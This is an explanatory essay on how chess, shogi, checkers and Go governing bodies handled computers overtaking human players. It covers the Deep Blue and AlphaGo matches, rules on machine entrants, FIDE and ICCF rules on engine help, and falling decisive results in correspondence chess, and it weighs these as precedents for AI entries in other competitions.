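# Chess and other games after computers surpassed human players: are their rule changes a useful precedent for AI in human competitions?

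## When computers overtook human players, and which rules this affected

Chess, checkers, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go are two-player board games in which both players see the whole position and luck plays almost no part. Computers now play all four better than any human. People still hold championships with titles, prize money and rankings, and the bodies that run them have changed some of their rules because of computers. Organisers of contests in writing, art, music, programming and mathematics now receive AI entries, and these games are the obvious place for them to look for experience to learn from.

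An engine is a program that chooses or evaluates moves in a board game. It can play a whole game against a person, or show a person which move it rates highest. Most players today, and cheats, use engines in the second way.

### The matches

The dates usually given for when computers overtook human players come from public matches against champions or leading professionals. In the chess and Go scores, a win counts as one point, and a draw in chess counts as half a point.

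| Game | Program | Human opponent | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Chinook | Marion Tinsley, world champion | 1994 | Tinsley withdrew through illness after six draws; Chinook took the title |
| Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | 1997 | 3½–2½ to the program |
| Chess | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik, world champion | 2006 | 4–2 to the program |
| Shogi | Ponanza | Shinichi Sato, active professional | 2013 | Program won a single game |
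| Shogi | Ponanza | Amahiko Sato, holder of the Meijin title | 2017 | 2–0 to the program |
| Go | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, leading player of the previous decade | 2016 | 4–1 to the program |
| Go | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, world number one | 2017 | 3–0 to the program |

Some of these results are weaker evidence than they look. Tinsley beat Chinook in 1992, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws, and never lost a match to it. Chinook's record against other players is stronger evidence. In 1994 and 1995, it lost one of its 152 games against masters and grandmasters.

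Shogi programs took longer to improve, partly because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so the game does not simplify as chess does. The Japan Times' *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013) reported Shinichi Sato's defeat, the first public loss by an active professional to a program, and noted that Sato had the better position until the middle of the game. One such loss is weak evidence about the very best players. The Information Processing Society of Japan had been running a project to build a program that could beat them, but closed it in 2015 without getting the match. Matsubara (松原, 2015), in *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* ("Declaration ending the computer shogi project"), relied instead on a statistical analysis, which indicated that the programs had caught up with the top professionals, in the sense that they would probably win more games than they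 lost over a long series. A program played a top title holder in 2017, and the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence* records the match as the first time a program had beaten a reigning Meijin.

In Go, the change was abrupt. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote that the win over Lee came a decade earlier than many had predicted. Lee and AlphaGo played without a handicap, with two hours each plus overtime. Lee's win in the fourth game left some doubt about the margin, but only briefly. According to Wu, in *Google Brain Artificial Neural Networks*, the next version won all 60 of its games against leading professionals before the match with Ke Jie.

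### Chess: from a supercomputer to a phone

Two dates matter for chess, because a machine first beat the world champion more than a decade before anyone could carry a machine that strong. Comparing the two requires a common scale.

Chess has one in the Elo rating, a number that estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

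E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player's expected score is 0.50 against an opponent with an equal rating, about 0.76 with a 200-point lead and about 0.91 with a 400-point lead. After each game, the player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, have normally reached 2500 at some point. The best humans are rated a little above 2800.

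Deep Blue was a supercomputer that passed the hardest parts of the calculation to purpose-built chess chips, as Murray Campbell, one of its builders, explained in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. IBM's company history page, *Deep Blue*, gives its speed as 200 million positions a second on 32 processors. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. Campbell thought a draw was the most likely result of the 1997 match, and still expected one going into the last game.

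It is doubtful that Deep Blue was the better player. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), a history of the contest, puts an engine rating of 2750 in the title of its chapter on 1996 and 1997, when Kasparov's rating was about 2800. Kramnik, who wrote the book's foreword, is convinced that Kasparov was still much stronger and lost on nerves. While preparing for a match of his own, Kramnik went through the 1997 games with the commercial engine Fritz on a laptop. He found that Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the move depended on deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better one when it depended on judgement. This is one expert's reading of six games, and he had helped Kasparov train, but it fits the ratings. Kramnik then drew with Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost to it in 2006, and writes that "by around 2010 there was no chance anymore for the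 human side". Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University, wrote thirteen years after the Deep Blue match that there was little question the best engines were stronger than the best humans.

Those judgements concern the best engines on good hardware. The evidence for phones starts with a tournament in Buenos Aires in August 2009, where the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on an HTC handset, won nine games and drew one. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, the engine maker's own account, gives this as a performance of 2938, the rating at which a player would be expected to make that score. This figure is consistent with the formula above, which adds about 511 points to the opponents' average rating of 2427 for a score of 95%. But a score that close to perfect gives only a rough estimate of a player's rating. One more draw in place of a win would have lowered the figure to about 2809, and for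 ten wins the formula gives no finite rating.

The opposition was also modest by world standards. Three of the ten were grandmasters, the highest rated at 2522, and the phone beat two of them and drew with the third. A player rated 2522 would be expected to score about 16% against the world's top-rated human of that summer. So the tournament showed that a phone could beat some grandmasters, but not that it could beat the strongest ones. A few years later, Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, said in an interview cited in Ganesan's *Using Deep Fritz 14 on a smartphone* that phones were now strong enough to beat the world champion. Ganesan was testing the claim on a two-year-old LG Nexus 5, a model that went on sale in late 2013, so the article dates from around 2015. No single match shows when phones overtook the best human players, but it happened sometime between 2009 and the mid-2010s.

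This later change made cheating cheap and easy, because a strong chess program could now run on the phone that almost everybody already carried into tournament halls, where nobody could have smuggled Deep Blue. Pocket Fritz examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed, but made up the difference by choosing more carefully which lines to examine and evaluating the positions at the end of them more accurately. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) listed the previous version at €49.99.

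Most players had reason to worry about computer cheating well before phones surpassed the world champion. A cheat needs an engine stronger than both themselves and their opponent, and in the 1980s a mediocre program on a home computer was strong enough for a club player. Phones made cheating easier to conceal, and once they could outplay the world champion, even the best players could gain from using one.

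### Who makes the rules in chess

How easily a player can consult an engine depends on where and how fast the game is played. Over-the-board chess is played face to face, with a clock and an official, called the arbiter, in the room. Correspondence chess is played remotely, with days for each move and nobody watching the players. They once sent each move by postcard, according to The Strong, a museum of play in the United States, and now use a server. Online chess has the short clocks of over-the-board play, but in most games nobody is watching the players, as in correspondence chess.

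Different bodies govern these forms of chess. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, from its French initials) sets the laws, ratings, titles and penalties for over-the-board chess. National federations run their countries' championships and leagues and select national teams, and some keep their own rating lists. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) has its own titles and ratings, and lets players use engines. Online platforms such as Chess.com, a company, and Lichess, a free site run by a charity, write their own terms of use, calculate their own ratings and close the accounts of people they believe have cheated. Losing an account does not by itself bar a player from FIDE tournaments.

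### Four kinds of rule

These bodies changed several different things in response to engines, and grouping them as "the chess rules on computers" leaves out most of what an organiser of other competitions would want to know.

An entry rule determines who or what may compete, receive a rating and win prizes. The Buenos Aires tournament's rule allowed a phone to compete under its own name, and ChessBase remarked at the time that few tournaments still allowed this.

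Assistance rules determine what outside help a human competitor may use and when. FIDE's Laws of Chess forbid players to use notes, advice or a second board during a game, but players may prepare with an engine the evening before.

Rules of format and supervision make forbidden help hard to get. Long games used to stop overnight and resume the next day, which gave both players hours to study the position. When engines could analyse the position for them, organisers had players finish in one sitting instead.

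Rules on proof and penalties determine what counts as evidence of cheating, who decides, and what the offender loses. Under FIDE's laws, a player found carrying an unauthorised phone in the playing area normally loses the game, and the arbiter does not have to prove that the player looked at it.

Entry rules deal with machines that compete openly. The other three kinds of rule deal with machine moves played under a human's name, and they depend on each other. Without supervision, a ban on help relies on players' honesty. Where supervision has gaps, someone must eventually judge a suspected player, and the standard of proof then matters a great deal. Supervision and punishment also depend on the ban, since a body that permits engines, as the ICCF does, has no reason to search for engine use or punish it. Deep Blue's win in 1997 mainly affected entry rules, because a machine of that size could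 only take part with the organiser's knowledge. The other three kinds of rule came under pressure when engines became cheap.

### Three uses of the precedent

People who bring up chess in arguments about AI and human contests tend to mean one of three things, and each needs different evidence.

Some people cite chess as proof that human contests can survive superior machines. The Strong, for example, says that some commentators in 1997 predicted the end of human chess, but that the game thrived because computers gave people suitable opponents, better training and places to meet. Testing this claim requires figures for players and audiences, and evidence of whether computers caused any change, since a game can grow for unrelated reasons. Even if chess clearly succeeded, people might not value a short-story prize or a photography award for the same reasons as a chess match.

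Others treat chess as a set of rules to copy. A rule is worth copying if it worked in chess and the conditions it relied on exist in the other contest, regardless of how popular chess is. A chess game starts and ends at known times, is played in front of an opponent, and leaves a complete record of moves that an engine can grade one by one. A novelist works alone for a year and submits a finished text. A programming contest with a five-hour limit is much closer to chess than a novel is. Whether a rule is worth copying may therefore well differ between contests, and between kinds of rule within the same contest.

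Organisers of other competitions can also learn from the failures in chess, such as bans that could not be enforced, cheats who went undetected for years, and accusations that nobody could prove or disprove. A failure is relevant to another competition only if its cause is present there too. The organiser of a take-home essay prize can learn very little from a method that failed because phones are small, but may learn a good deal from one that failed because honest and dishonest results look alike.

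## Deciding whether machines may enter

Chess organisers first faced this decision in 1967, thirty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and they let the machine play. Levy, in *The World Computer Championships*, dates the history of programs in tournaments from February of that year, when MacHack VI appeared. Richard Greenblatt had written the program as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jonathan Schaeffer, in a ChessBase article, quotes Greenblatt's recollection that it played in about half a dozen human tournaments and that its best results were a win against a player rated 1720 and a draw with one rated 1880.

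MacHack was about as strong as an ordinary club player. Greenblatt believed its official rating was 1523, while Berliner (1988) put it at about 1440 in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*. At one local event it won the Class D prize, which was meant for human players in one of the lower rating bands. The US Chess Federation, now called US Chess, responded by making the program an honorary member.

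### Computers as members

US Chess later created a separate membership category for computers. Much of what happened next is known mainly from the recollections of players and tournament directors. In *No Computers Allowed (TLA)*, a thread on the federation's forum, Jones asked whether tournament announcements (TLAs) still needed the phrase "no computers allowed". Several people who replied recalled that computers joined under category M and that all had the surname Compx in the ratings database.

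The US Chess (2020) rulebook still included membership terms for computer programs, long after programs had stopped competing. A program's originator or legal owner could register it for the same dues as a person, but someone who had only bought a chess computer could not enter it. A registered program could play in rated tournaments, though restrictions could apply, and it received a rating and a magazine subscription. Only experimental programs qualified, and manufacturers of commercial ones had to get their ratings through the federation's Computer Rating Agency.

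The rules also had to cover the operator, who moved the pieces for the program and might be tempted to help it. Under the American rules, the operator could choose any settings before the game but could not change them during play in a way that might affect the result. The operator could still resign or agree to a draw for the program, and could consult other people about either decision if they had no interest in the result. FIDE's *Playing Rules for Computers* were stricter. The operator could offer a draw only when the program instructed it, and could consult only one person, whom the arbiter had accepted beforehand, before resigning or answering a draw offer.

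### Players who refused

In the 1980s, players could decline to be paired with a computer. Berliner, whose team at Carnegie Mellon University built the program Hitech, wrote in 1988 that about a third of players did so. One player in the forum thread remembered that most players at the World Open, a large American tournament, had signed an opt-out sheet. He had missed the sheet, was paired with Hitech and beat it.

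The programs could not win prizes at most of these events, but a loss to one still counted in the human's score. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2000 can expect about 0.09 points from a game against a program rated 2400, while a rival in the same tournament may face an opponent of their own strength. The same player also recalled that people did not enjoy being ground down for four to six hours by a machine that never tired.

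Refusals also affected the rest of the tournament. Most open tournaments use the Swiss system, in which nobody is knocked out and each round pairs players with equal or similar scores. When the leaders refuse to play the computer, the director has to find it an opponent further down the table. At one such event, a computer with 2½ points was paired with a person who had 1. Someone in the thread worked through the results and concluded that at least five of the fifteen humans must have opted out. That is the same proportion as Berliner's, but it is a minimum from a single event. Refusals also made the computer's result less informative, because it no longer faced some of the strongest players, and the main reason for entering it was to measure its strength.

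### Hitech and the Pennsylvania title

Hitech finished first in the Pennsylvania State Championship in 1987. A dispute over whether a computer could be state champion arose only afterwards. For 1988 the organisers decided in advance that a computer could win the title, but not the $400 first prize or the trophy.

The field that July had 46 players, eight of them masters. Before the last round, Ed Formanek, an International Master (one title below grandmaster), had won all four of his games and led Hitech by half a point. He needed only a draw against Hitech to become champion, but he lost, and Hitech took the title with 4½ points out of 5. Formanek then gave Hitech the trophy he had received, saying that the machine clearly deserved it.

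Hitech received no prize money, but its games still affected the human players' standings. Formanek went into the last round at least a point ahead of every other human in the tournament, lost to Hitech, and finished level with three of them. Under the later American rule, organisers distributed the ordinary prizes as though no computer had entered. That rule would have left Formanek in the same tie, because his loss would still have counted.

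FIDE adopted much the same rule on prizes. A provision from its 1993 General Assembly allows computers in human tournaments to receive "only special computer prizes, if any", so a program like MacHack could no longer win a Class D prize.

### From "no computers" to no rule at all

Organisers began excluding computers before any general ban existed. According to the forum thread, more players opted out of facing computers as the programs improved, until the federation allowed organisers to announce in advance that computers could not enter. In the early 1990s, one organiser had let computers enter, but they could not win prizes and players could refuse to play them. So many refused that he could no longer make the pairings work, and he stopped accepting computers.

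A later version of the American rules reversed the default. Computers could enter a rated tournament only if the organizers stated this prominently in all advance publicity, and they were excluded if the announcement in the federation's magazine lacked the symbol "C". Players at an event that had advertised computers could no longer object to being paired with one, on the grounds that they had consented by entering. They therefore had to decide whether to play computers before paying the entry fee instead of when the pairings went up, which protected the tournament from the gaps that refusals had caused.

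Organisers had another reason not to admit experimental programs. If a computer that was not registered with FIDE took part, none of the event's games could count for FIDE ratings, even those between two humans.

The documents largely support the forum recollections. The 2020 rulebook confirms the advance-notice rule and the end of the right to refuse, and Berliner's article confirms that the right existed in 1988. The date of the change is less certain, though one participant placed it between the 1993 and 2003 editions of the rulebook. The change may have helped to drive out the last computers if it came early in that period, but by the later years they had already left.

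Participants' memories of when computers stopped entering were less reliable. Some thought no computer had entered since 1991 or 1992, but the thread also links to official results for nine events between January 1992 and June 1995. In later posts in *No Computers Allowed (TLA)*, participants used the membership records to identify the two machines that were probably the last to play humans in rated American tournaments. B P played its last rated game in March 1995, and Spector played in the Concord Open that June. The last active computer membership, B P's, expired in 2001.

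Computers had disappeared from American tournaments about two years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In 1988, a third of players were already refusing to play computers. Hitech was then rated about 2400, which put it among the top 150 players in the country but far below the world champion. It had scored 15–0 against players rated below 2200 and 1–7 against members of the American top 50. Players in open tournaments cared about whether the machine could beat them, and by then it could beat nearly all of them.

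Organisers' refusals were probably not the only reason developers stayed away from human events. They had entered these events to find out how strong their programs were and to get a rating they could advertise, and several people in the thread thought developers no longer needed to once programs could be tested against each other. Nobody counted how many developers stayed away by choice and how many were turned down.

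Almost three decades later, US Chess formally ended computer participation, though no computers were entering by then. A motion in its *2023 Delegates Call* (2023) proposed deleting the whole rule on computer participants, on the ground that the federation should rate only games between humans. The delegates passed the motion that August, according to US Chess' *Compliance Report*, and the federation's *Official Rules of Chess* (2025) lists the deletion in the 2024 update.

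### Engines in their own events

Events for computers alone began before the exclusion. The first took place in 1970 at the New York Hilton, during the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Six programs played three rounds. Most ran on machines far from New York and sent their moves by telephone. CHESS 3.0, from Northwestern University, won all three games. Several hundred spectators came each evening, cheering good moves and hissing bad ones.

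The championship ran every year until 1994. Levy, who commented on the games from 1971, thought its main value was that programmers talked to each other between rounds and went home with new ideas. Greenblatt did not enter MacHack, partly because he was busy and partly because he thought it better for the field if anyone could take a program to a local tournament whenever it was ready, instead of playing four or five games once a year. For two decades, developers could enter both kinds of event. After human tournaments stopped admitting programs, developers had only the computer events and private testing.

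Most evidence of engine strength now comes from private testing. Testers run engines against each other automatically, often for thousands of games on fixed hardware, and publish lists of the resulting Elo ratings. Schaeffer writes that program ratings rose from roughly 1400 in 1970 to "almost 4000 today". That rating is not directly comparable with the best human rating, a little above 2800, because the two come from separate groups of players.

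An engine rated 3600 has an expected score of 0.64 against one rated 3500. If the testers subtracted 300 points from every engine's rating, the expected score would still be 0.64, because it depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Engine ratings can therefore be compared with human ratings only if engines and humans have played each other. MacHack and Hitech earned their ratings against people, so those ratings can be compared with a person's, at least roughly.

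It would be hard to arrange enough new games between humans and engines to measure the gap in strength. If an engine were 1,100 rating points stronger than a human, the human would be expected to score about one point in 560 games, equivalent to one draw in 280. The engine would almost certainly win every game in a match of normal length, so the result could not be used to calculate the size of the gap.

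Even a correct adjustment for the whole list might not be enough. A new version of an engine can regularly beat the previous version and gain 100 points on the list, while humans lose to both every time. A 100-point gap between engines therefore may not correspond to a 100-point gap in results against people. An engine's rating also depends on its hardware and time per move. Results against people can change too, as players learn how an engine plays. Berliner attributed much of Hitech's rise to 2359 in 1986 to opponents who carelessly threw away winning positions. Two years later, some players were collecting its games and studying its weaknesses.

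### The shogi association's restriction

In October 2005, the Japan Shogi Association told its professionals not to play computers in public without its permission, according to The Japan Times' *Shogi pros warned not to play computers* (2005). Amateur shogi was more open to machines. In June 2005, a national amateur tournament in Tokyo had admitted the program Gekisashi, which reached the last 16.

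The association seems to have acted because of a game in September, when the professional Takanori Hashimoto played the program Tacos in public, without a handicap, at a tournament in Komatsu. The Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) described it as the first such game in the history of computer shogi. Tacos had the advantage until about the 80th move, and JAIST reported that many in the audience expected it to win. Hashimoto then found a defence, and the program started playing strangely.

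Kazuyoshi Nishimura, a director of the association, said that a single loss could make professionals seem weaker than the software. The association's head, Kunio Yonenaga, gave a commercial reason: "A match with a computer has a market value of its own." Both reasons concern the standing and income of professionals, whereas American players were worried about their own results in a particular tournament.

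*Recent computer progress in Shogi*, by Joaz Banbeck, quotes a Wikipedia passage that calls the measure a ban and says it prevented anyone from rating computers against professionals. "Ban" is too strong for what The Japan Times reported, since the association could give permission, and professionals did play programs publicly in later years. But the passage is right about ratings, because there will be few games if one body decides which ones take place. Ten years later, the Information Processing Society of Japan still had to rely on statistical analysis to argue that programs had caught up.

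### Choosing between the options

A ban is the simplest choice and protects every human's result, but it stops only machines that enter openly. If entrants send in their work from home, anyone can submit a machine's work under their own name.

Admitting machines but making them ineligible for prizes lets developers test them against people and lets the public see how they compare. How much this disadvantages the human entrants depends on the format. In a Swiss tournament, the machine takes points from some people and not others, as Formanek found. If everyone works separately on the same problems and is marked against a fixed standard, organisers can remove the machine from the ranking without changing any human's score. Unranked entry therefore suits an olympiad or a coding final, where AI systems have attempted the contestants' problems, better than it suited open chess tournaments. The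 organiser still has to decide beforehand whether a machine can hold the title, or risk a dispute like the one in Pennsylvania in 1987.

A separate division keeps machines out of the human results, and six entrants were enough to start one in 1970. Organisers have since created separate divisions for teams of humans and engines, and for AI-made work in some art contests. This arrangement suits developers who mainly want to compare their systems with each other, but the results gradually lose any connection to human performance, as the engine rating lists have.

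In an exhibition match, the only person who faces the machine has chosen to play it, and nobody else's tournament is affected. The two sides can negotiate the conditions and sell tickets. But a match is too short to measure strength well, and the human's loss may get far more attention than an ordinary tournament defeat. The shogi association wanted control over these matches because a loss could draw such attention and because it expected the matches to make money.

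## Deciding what help a human competitor may use

Chess has tried two opposite rules on what help human players may use. Over-the-board players may use engines freely before a game but not during it. Correspondence players in ICCF events may consult an engine on every move.

### Over-the-board chess: engines before the game only

In over-the-board chess, Article 11.3.1 of FIDE's Laws of Chess forbids players to use notes, sources of information or advice during play, or to analyse any game on another board.

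Under Article 11.3.2, players may not have an electronic device in the playing venue, which includes the toilets, refreshment area and smoking area, unless the arbiter has specifically approved it. An event's regulations may let players keep a device in a bag if it is completely switched off, the bag is where the arbiter agrees, and they do not use the bag without permission. A player found carrying a device loses the game unless the regulations set a milder penalty. Under Article 11.3.3, the arbiter or someone the arbiter authorises may inspect a player's clothes, bags or body. The inspection must be private, and the inspector must be of the same gender as the player.

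An older edition of FIDE's Laws had almost the same sentence about notes, advice and second boards. Engines did not require a new principle, because a program that suggests moves is a source of advice, like a whispering friend. The present edition took effect on 1 January 2023, according to FIDE. A task force was rewriting the Laws in late 2025, when FIDE (2025) put the project on its rules commission's agenda.

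Article 11.3 does not limit preparation. Before a game, a player can spend months using an engine to look for new ideas in the openings an opponent likes. FIDE could hardly forbid this, since players prepare at home, and books, coaches and training partners were legal long before engines were strong.

There is also a principled reason to allow engine help only before play starts. During the game, a player can use an engine's analysis only by remembering it, and the opponent can leave the prepared moves at any point. After that, both players have to think for themselves. Computers still affect the result, because better preparation may give a player a better position or save an hour on the clock. But most games contain many decisions that neither player prepared. The boundary between preparation and play was less clear when long games stopped overnight.

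Poker has a similar rule. Its equivalent of an engine is a solver, a program that calculates a strategy opponents would find very hard to exploit. Players study solvers' answers between sessions, but the large online poker sites forbid consulting one during play, which the sites call real-time assistance.

Memory limits the value of this study too. A solver may recommend betting with a hand some of the time and checking otherwise, in proportions that depend on the cards, the bets and the players' remaining chips. Nobody can memorise more than a small part of this. Poker organisers have to define "during play" more carefully than chess organisers, because a session consists of many short hands and a player could look something up between them.

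### Correspondence chess: engines on every move

Under the ICCF rules for 2026, players "must decide their own moves", but they may first consult any publicly available source, including books, databases of past games, engines far stronger than any grandmaster, and endgame tablebases, which give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. They may not discuss a game in progress with another person, except with teammates or the captain in a team event.

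The words "publicly available" suggest a reason for this apparent oddity. Anyone can get a strong engine, whereas few players have a grandmaster to call on. The requirement that players decide their own moves restricts them little in practice, since a player who always accepts the engine's first choice has still made a decision. Federations cannot opt out, because in 2025 the ICCF's Congress added a requirement that every ICCF-rated event allow computers.

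The ICCF adopted this policy in a form of chess that already allowed a lot of help. Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that correspondence players used to rely mainly on printed sources. Moving from books to databases was a small step, and an engine could then check the analysis in both.

Enforcement was the other consideration. Wharam, in *Using computers in correspondence chess*, argues that a ban is unenforceable and that the only practical solution is to accept that some players will use engines, as he says the ICCF did. Wharam holds the ICCF's International Master title. He does not want to submit an engine's moves himself, and he does about 90% of his thinking while cycling or walking. He is a fairly credible witness because he is defending a rule that does not suit his own way of playing, but he took no part in the ICCF's decision.

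The difficulty of enforcing a ban cannot fully explain why the ICCF allows engines, because other organisers face the same difficulty and still ban them. Chess.com forbids engines in its "daily" games, a form of correspondence chess, and runs computer checks on the winners' games. Demand for its 2023 daily championship was so high that it capped entries at 35,000. US Chess also prohibits engines in its correspondence events. These bans presumably miss some cheats. The ICCF chose to let everybody use the same kind of help rather than impose a ban that some players would break.

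### What happened to the results

Leonardo Ljubicic, who had just won the 28th world championship, said in an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2016) that a player could no longer do well in ICCF events without an engine. He won four games in the final and drew twelve.

Wins then became much rarer. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) examined the 32nd final, which the American Jon Edwards won with two wins and 14 draws. One of the two opponents he beat had apparently entered the wrong move. The other seems to have forfeited nearly all of his games, some of them in good positions. Leaving such cases aside, The Spectator counted one decisive game among the other 120.

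The 33rd final began in November 2022 and ended in August 2025. Tani (2025) reported 126 draws and ten wins to the ICCF's Congress in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. All ten wins occurred because Aleksandr Dronov, a former world champion, died during the event. The ten players credited with these wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title.

The 17 players in the final met each other once, for a total of 136 games. The ten champions each scored 8½ points out of 16. The six other surviving players drew all their games, including those against Dronov, and finished with 8. The champions seem to have been the players who had not finished their games with Dronov when he died.

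The ICCF's normal tie-breaks could not separate the ten champions. The first is the number of wins, and each had one. The second gives more credit for points against high-scoring opponents, but all ten had beaten the same man and drawn with everyone else. The third is the results among the tied players, which were all draws. The ICCF has since changed its rule for when a player dies, so that in most individual events adjudicators will judge the unfinished games on their positions.

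The champions' margins over a longer period show how much the event has changed.

| World championship final | Champion | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (1960s) | Hans Berliner | +12 |
| 28th | Leonardo Ljubicic | +4 |
| 32nd | Jon Edwards | +2 |
| 33rd | Ten players | +1 |

Berliner, who later built Hitech, finished three points ahead of the field. A champion's margin doesn't show how often games were drawn, because one strong player can beat several weak ones while everyone else draws. But recent draw rates support the same conclusion. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the rate at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments.

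Draws also became more common in over-the-board chess as players improved and made fewer mistakes. Three quarters of the games in the 1886 world championship match were decisive, according to The Spectator, compared with less than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. Correspondence players with engines make even fewer mistakes and draw much more often.

The next final, the 34th, may not produce a champion. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) told that year's Congress that players had completed 54% of the final's games by August 2026, all of them draws. Under the 2026 rules, a player needs a positive score, meaning more wins than losses, to take first place in the championship series. If that rule applies and the remaining games are also draws, nobody will meet the requirement.

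### Whether the human still adds anything

Kasparov was among the first to promote contests between people using engines. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in what he called advanced chess. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. Kasparov hoped that a human and an engine together would avoid blunders and play better than either could alone. The match ended 3–3. Anand won the León event in each of the next three years, then lost to Kramnik in 2002.

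In León, the players were leading grandmasters who sat in the same room with equal hardware. Freestyle chess, a series of online tournaments that began in 2005, dropped those conditions and let anyone enter, alone or in a team, with whatever computers they had. The organisers paid out €132,000 in prizes over four years. ZackS, a pair of American amateurs who were very good at using chess software, won the first tournament, although many people had expected grandmasters to win. At that time, knowing when to trust an engine could evidently matter more than playing strength.

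This advantage appears to have shrunk. In 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major benefit from adding a human to an engine. Kasparov still believed in 2017 that a good operator with an engine could beat the best machines. That same year, the engine Zor won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-engine team came third. This result counts against Kasparov's view, though one tournament cannot settle the question.

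Correspondence players have days for each move, which gives them more opportunity to improve on the engine, but they did not always manage it. *… but they need to use their own brains!!*, an article in the correspondence chess federation's magazine, ICCF Amici, describes a contest in which Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster with computer help, lost overall to six engines. Some people took his loss as a reason to ban engines. The article disagrees and argues that human players still had something to contribute.

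Edwards gives two examples of what that contribution used to be. Against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, he reached a position from a 2014 opening book. The book's move would have left White a pawn ahead, and the engines of the time rated it highly, but Black could have blocked the position and drawn. Edwards chose a different move, which led to an endgame he had worked out was winning, although the engines could not search deeply enough to find the win. Against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, he prepared a move that seemed at first to lose a piece. Deeper engine analysis confirmed that it was very strong.

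Writing in 2023, Edwards thought this had become much harder over the previous two years, as neural networks made engines better at judging positions. He thought humans' main hope was slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, and took 37 moves to induce Black to advance a single pawn. Forcing the next advance would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

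Edwards nevertheless denied that the best computers had simply won the 32nd final. In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he described his new opening moves and long-term plans as human ideas that he had checked by computer. He may have worked that way, but his two wins came against a player who entered the wrong move and another who forfeited, so they are poor evidence that his ideas affected his score.

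Better evidence would be hard to produce under present conditions. Suppose one player's judgement does improve on the engine, and the player draws 98% of their games and wins the rest. Their score is 51%, a lead of only 7 rating points by the Elo formula. They would have about a 72% chance of winning no games in a 16-game final, so a real difference in skill could go unnoticed for years.

### Edwards's warning to other fields

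Edwards drew a wider conclusion. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* grew out of a talk connected with the ICCF's 2023 Congress in Amsterdam, where the organisers had also arranged a symposium on the game's future (*The future of chess*, 2023). He calls correspondence chess "the canary in the coal mine". He argues that hard work and research used to win games, until nearly everyone could afford engines and databases that did the work better. Accountants, doctors, artists, lawyers and taxi drivers now have similar tools, and he expects their professions to come under stress within a decade. If computers make correspondence chess irrelevant, he thinks other disciplines will probably follow soon.

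The comparison with professions has a serious weakness. Two chess players who make no mistakes will almost certainly draw, and a contest full of draws has no winner. Accountants are not trying to beat each other in this way, and if they all had perfect software, their clients would get correct accounts. The accountants might lose work or income, but the evidence from correspondence chess is about how competitors rank, not how many professionals will be needed.

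It is more relevant to other competitions. When all entrants may use the same tool, and the tool determines most of the quality of the work, judges may struggle to tell the entrants apart. A story prize does not have to end in a draw, so the judges could still choose a winner, but their choice might have little to do with what the entrants themselves had done.

Over-the-board chess is also a counterexample, because its players have access to the same engines as correspondence players, yet their tournaments still have decisive games and clear winners. Strong engines caused the trouble in correspondence chess only because the rules let players use them during games and players had enough time to use them well.

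Correspondence chess also still matters to the people who play it. The preliminary round of the world championship had 180 players in 2025 and 221 in 2026. But norm tournaments, in which players try to earn titles, have recently drawn fewer players. Tani reported 1,023 players in 2023, 1,086 in 2024 and exactly 1,000 in 2025. The first half of 2026 had 406, compared with 504 in the first half of 2025.

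The clearest sign of trouble is that the ICCF has struggled to fill its world championship final. The 34th final started with 15 players because the ICCF could not find 17 who were both qualified and willing. The ICCF postponed the 35th from late 2026 to 2027, partly because it was unsure it could find 17 players for that one.

People were already predicting the end of correspondence chess in the 1990s. A review in The Independent suggested that a book by Tim Harding might be an obituary for the game, because of computers, fax machines and email. The minutes of the ICCF (1997) Congress record falling entries for traditional tournaments and a 27% drop in fee income, along with rapid growth in email play. By Edwards's own account, engines were still too weak in 1996 to have much influence. Some of the decline that people might now blame on engines therefore began before engines had much influence,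 and part of it was probably players moving from postcards to email.

### Attempts to separate the players again

The ICCF still lets players use engines and is looking for other ways to rank them. Its rules already include one method, the prediction criterion, which a tournament organiser can choose as the first tie-break. During a set part of the game, each player submits a move with a guess at the opponent's reply and their own answer to it. A correct guess earns a point. If the game is drawn, the player with more of these points gets a tie-break point, and Black gets it if they are level. If a player wins the game, that player gets the tie-break point regardless of the guesses.

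This will nearly always separate two players, but it may not reward the better one. Some replies are forced and easy to guess. For the others, knowing which engine the opponent uses may help more than understanding the position.

Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist from Slovenia, has proposed a scoring system that distinguishes between draws. A win is worth 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material at the end is worth 3–1, and an equal draw is worth 2–2. Draws before move 31 also count as equal. A rook against a knight is normally just a draw, but in this system the player with the rook would get three points and the opponent one.

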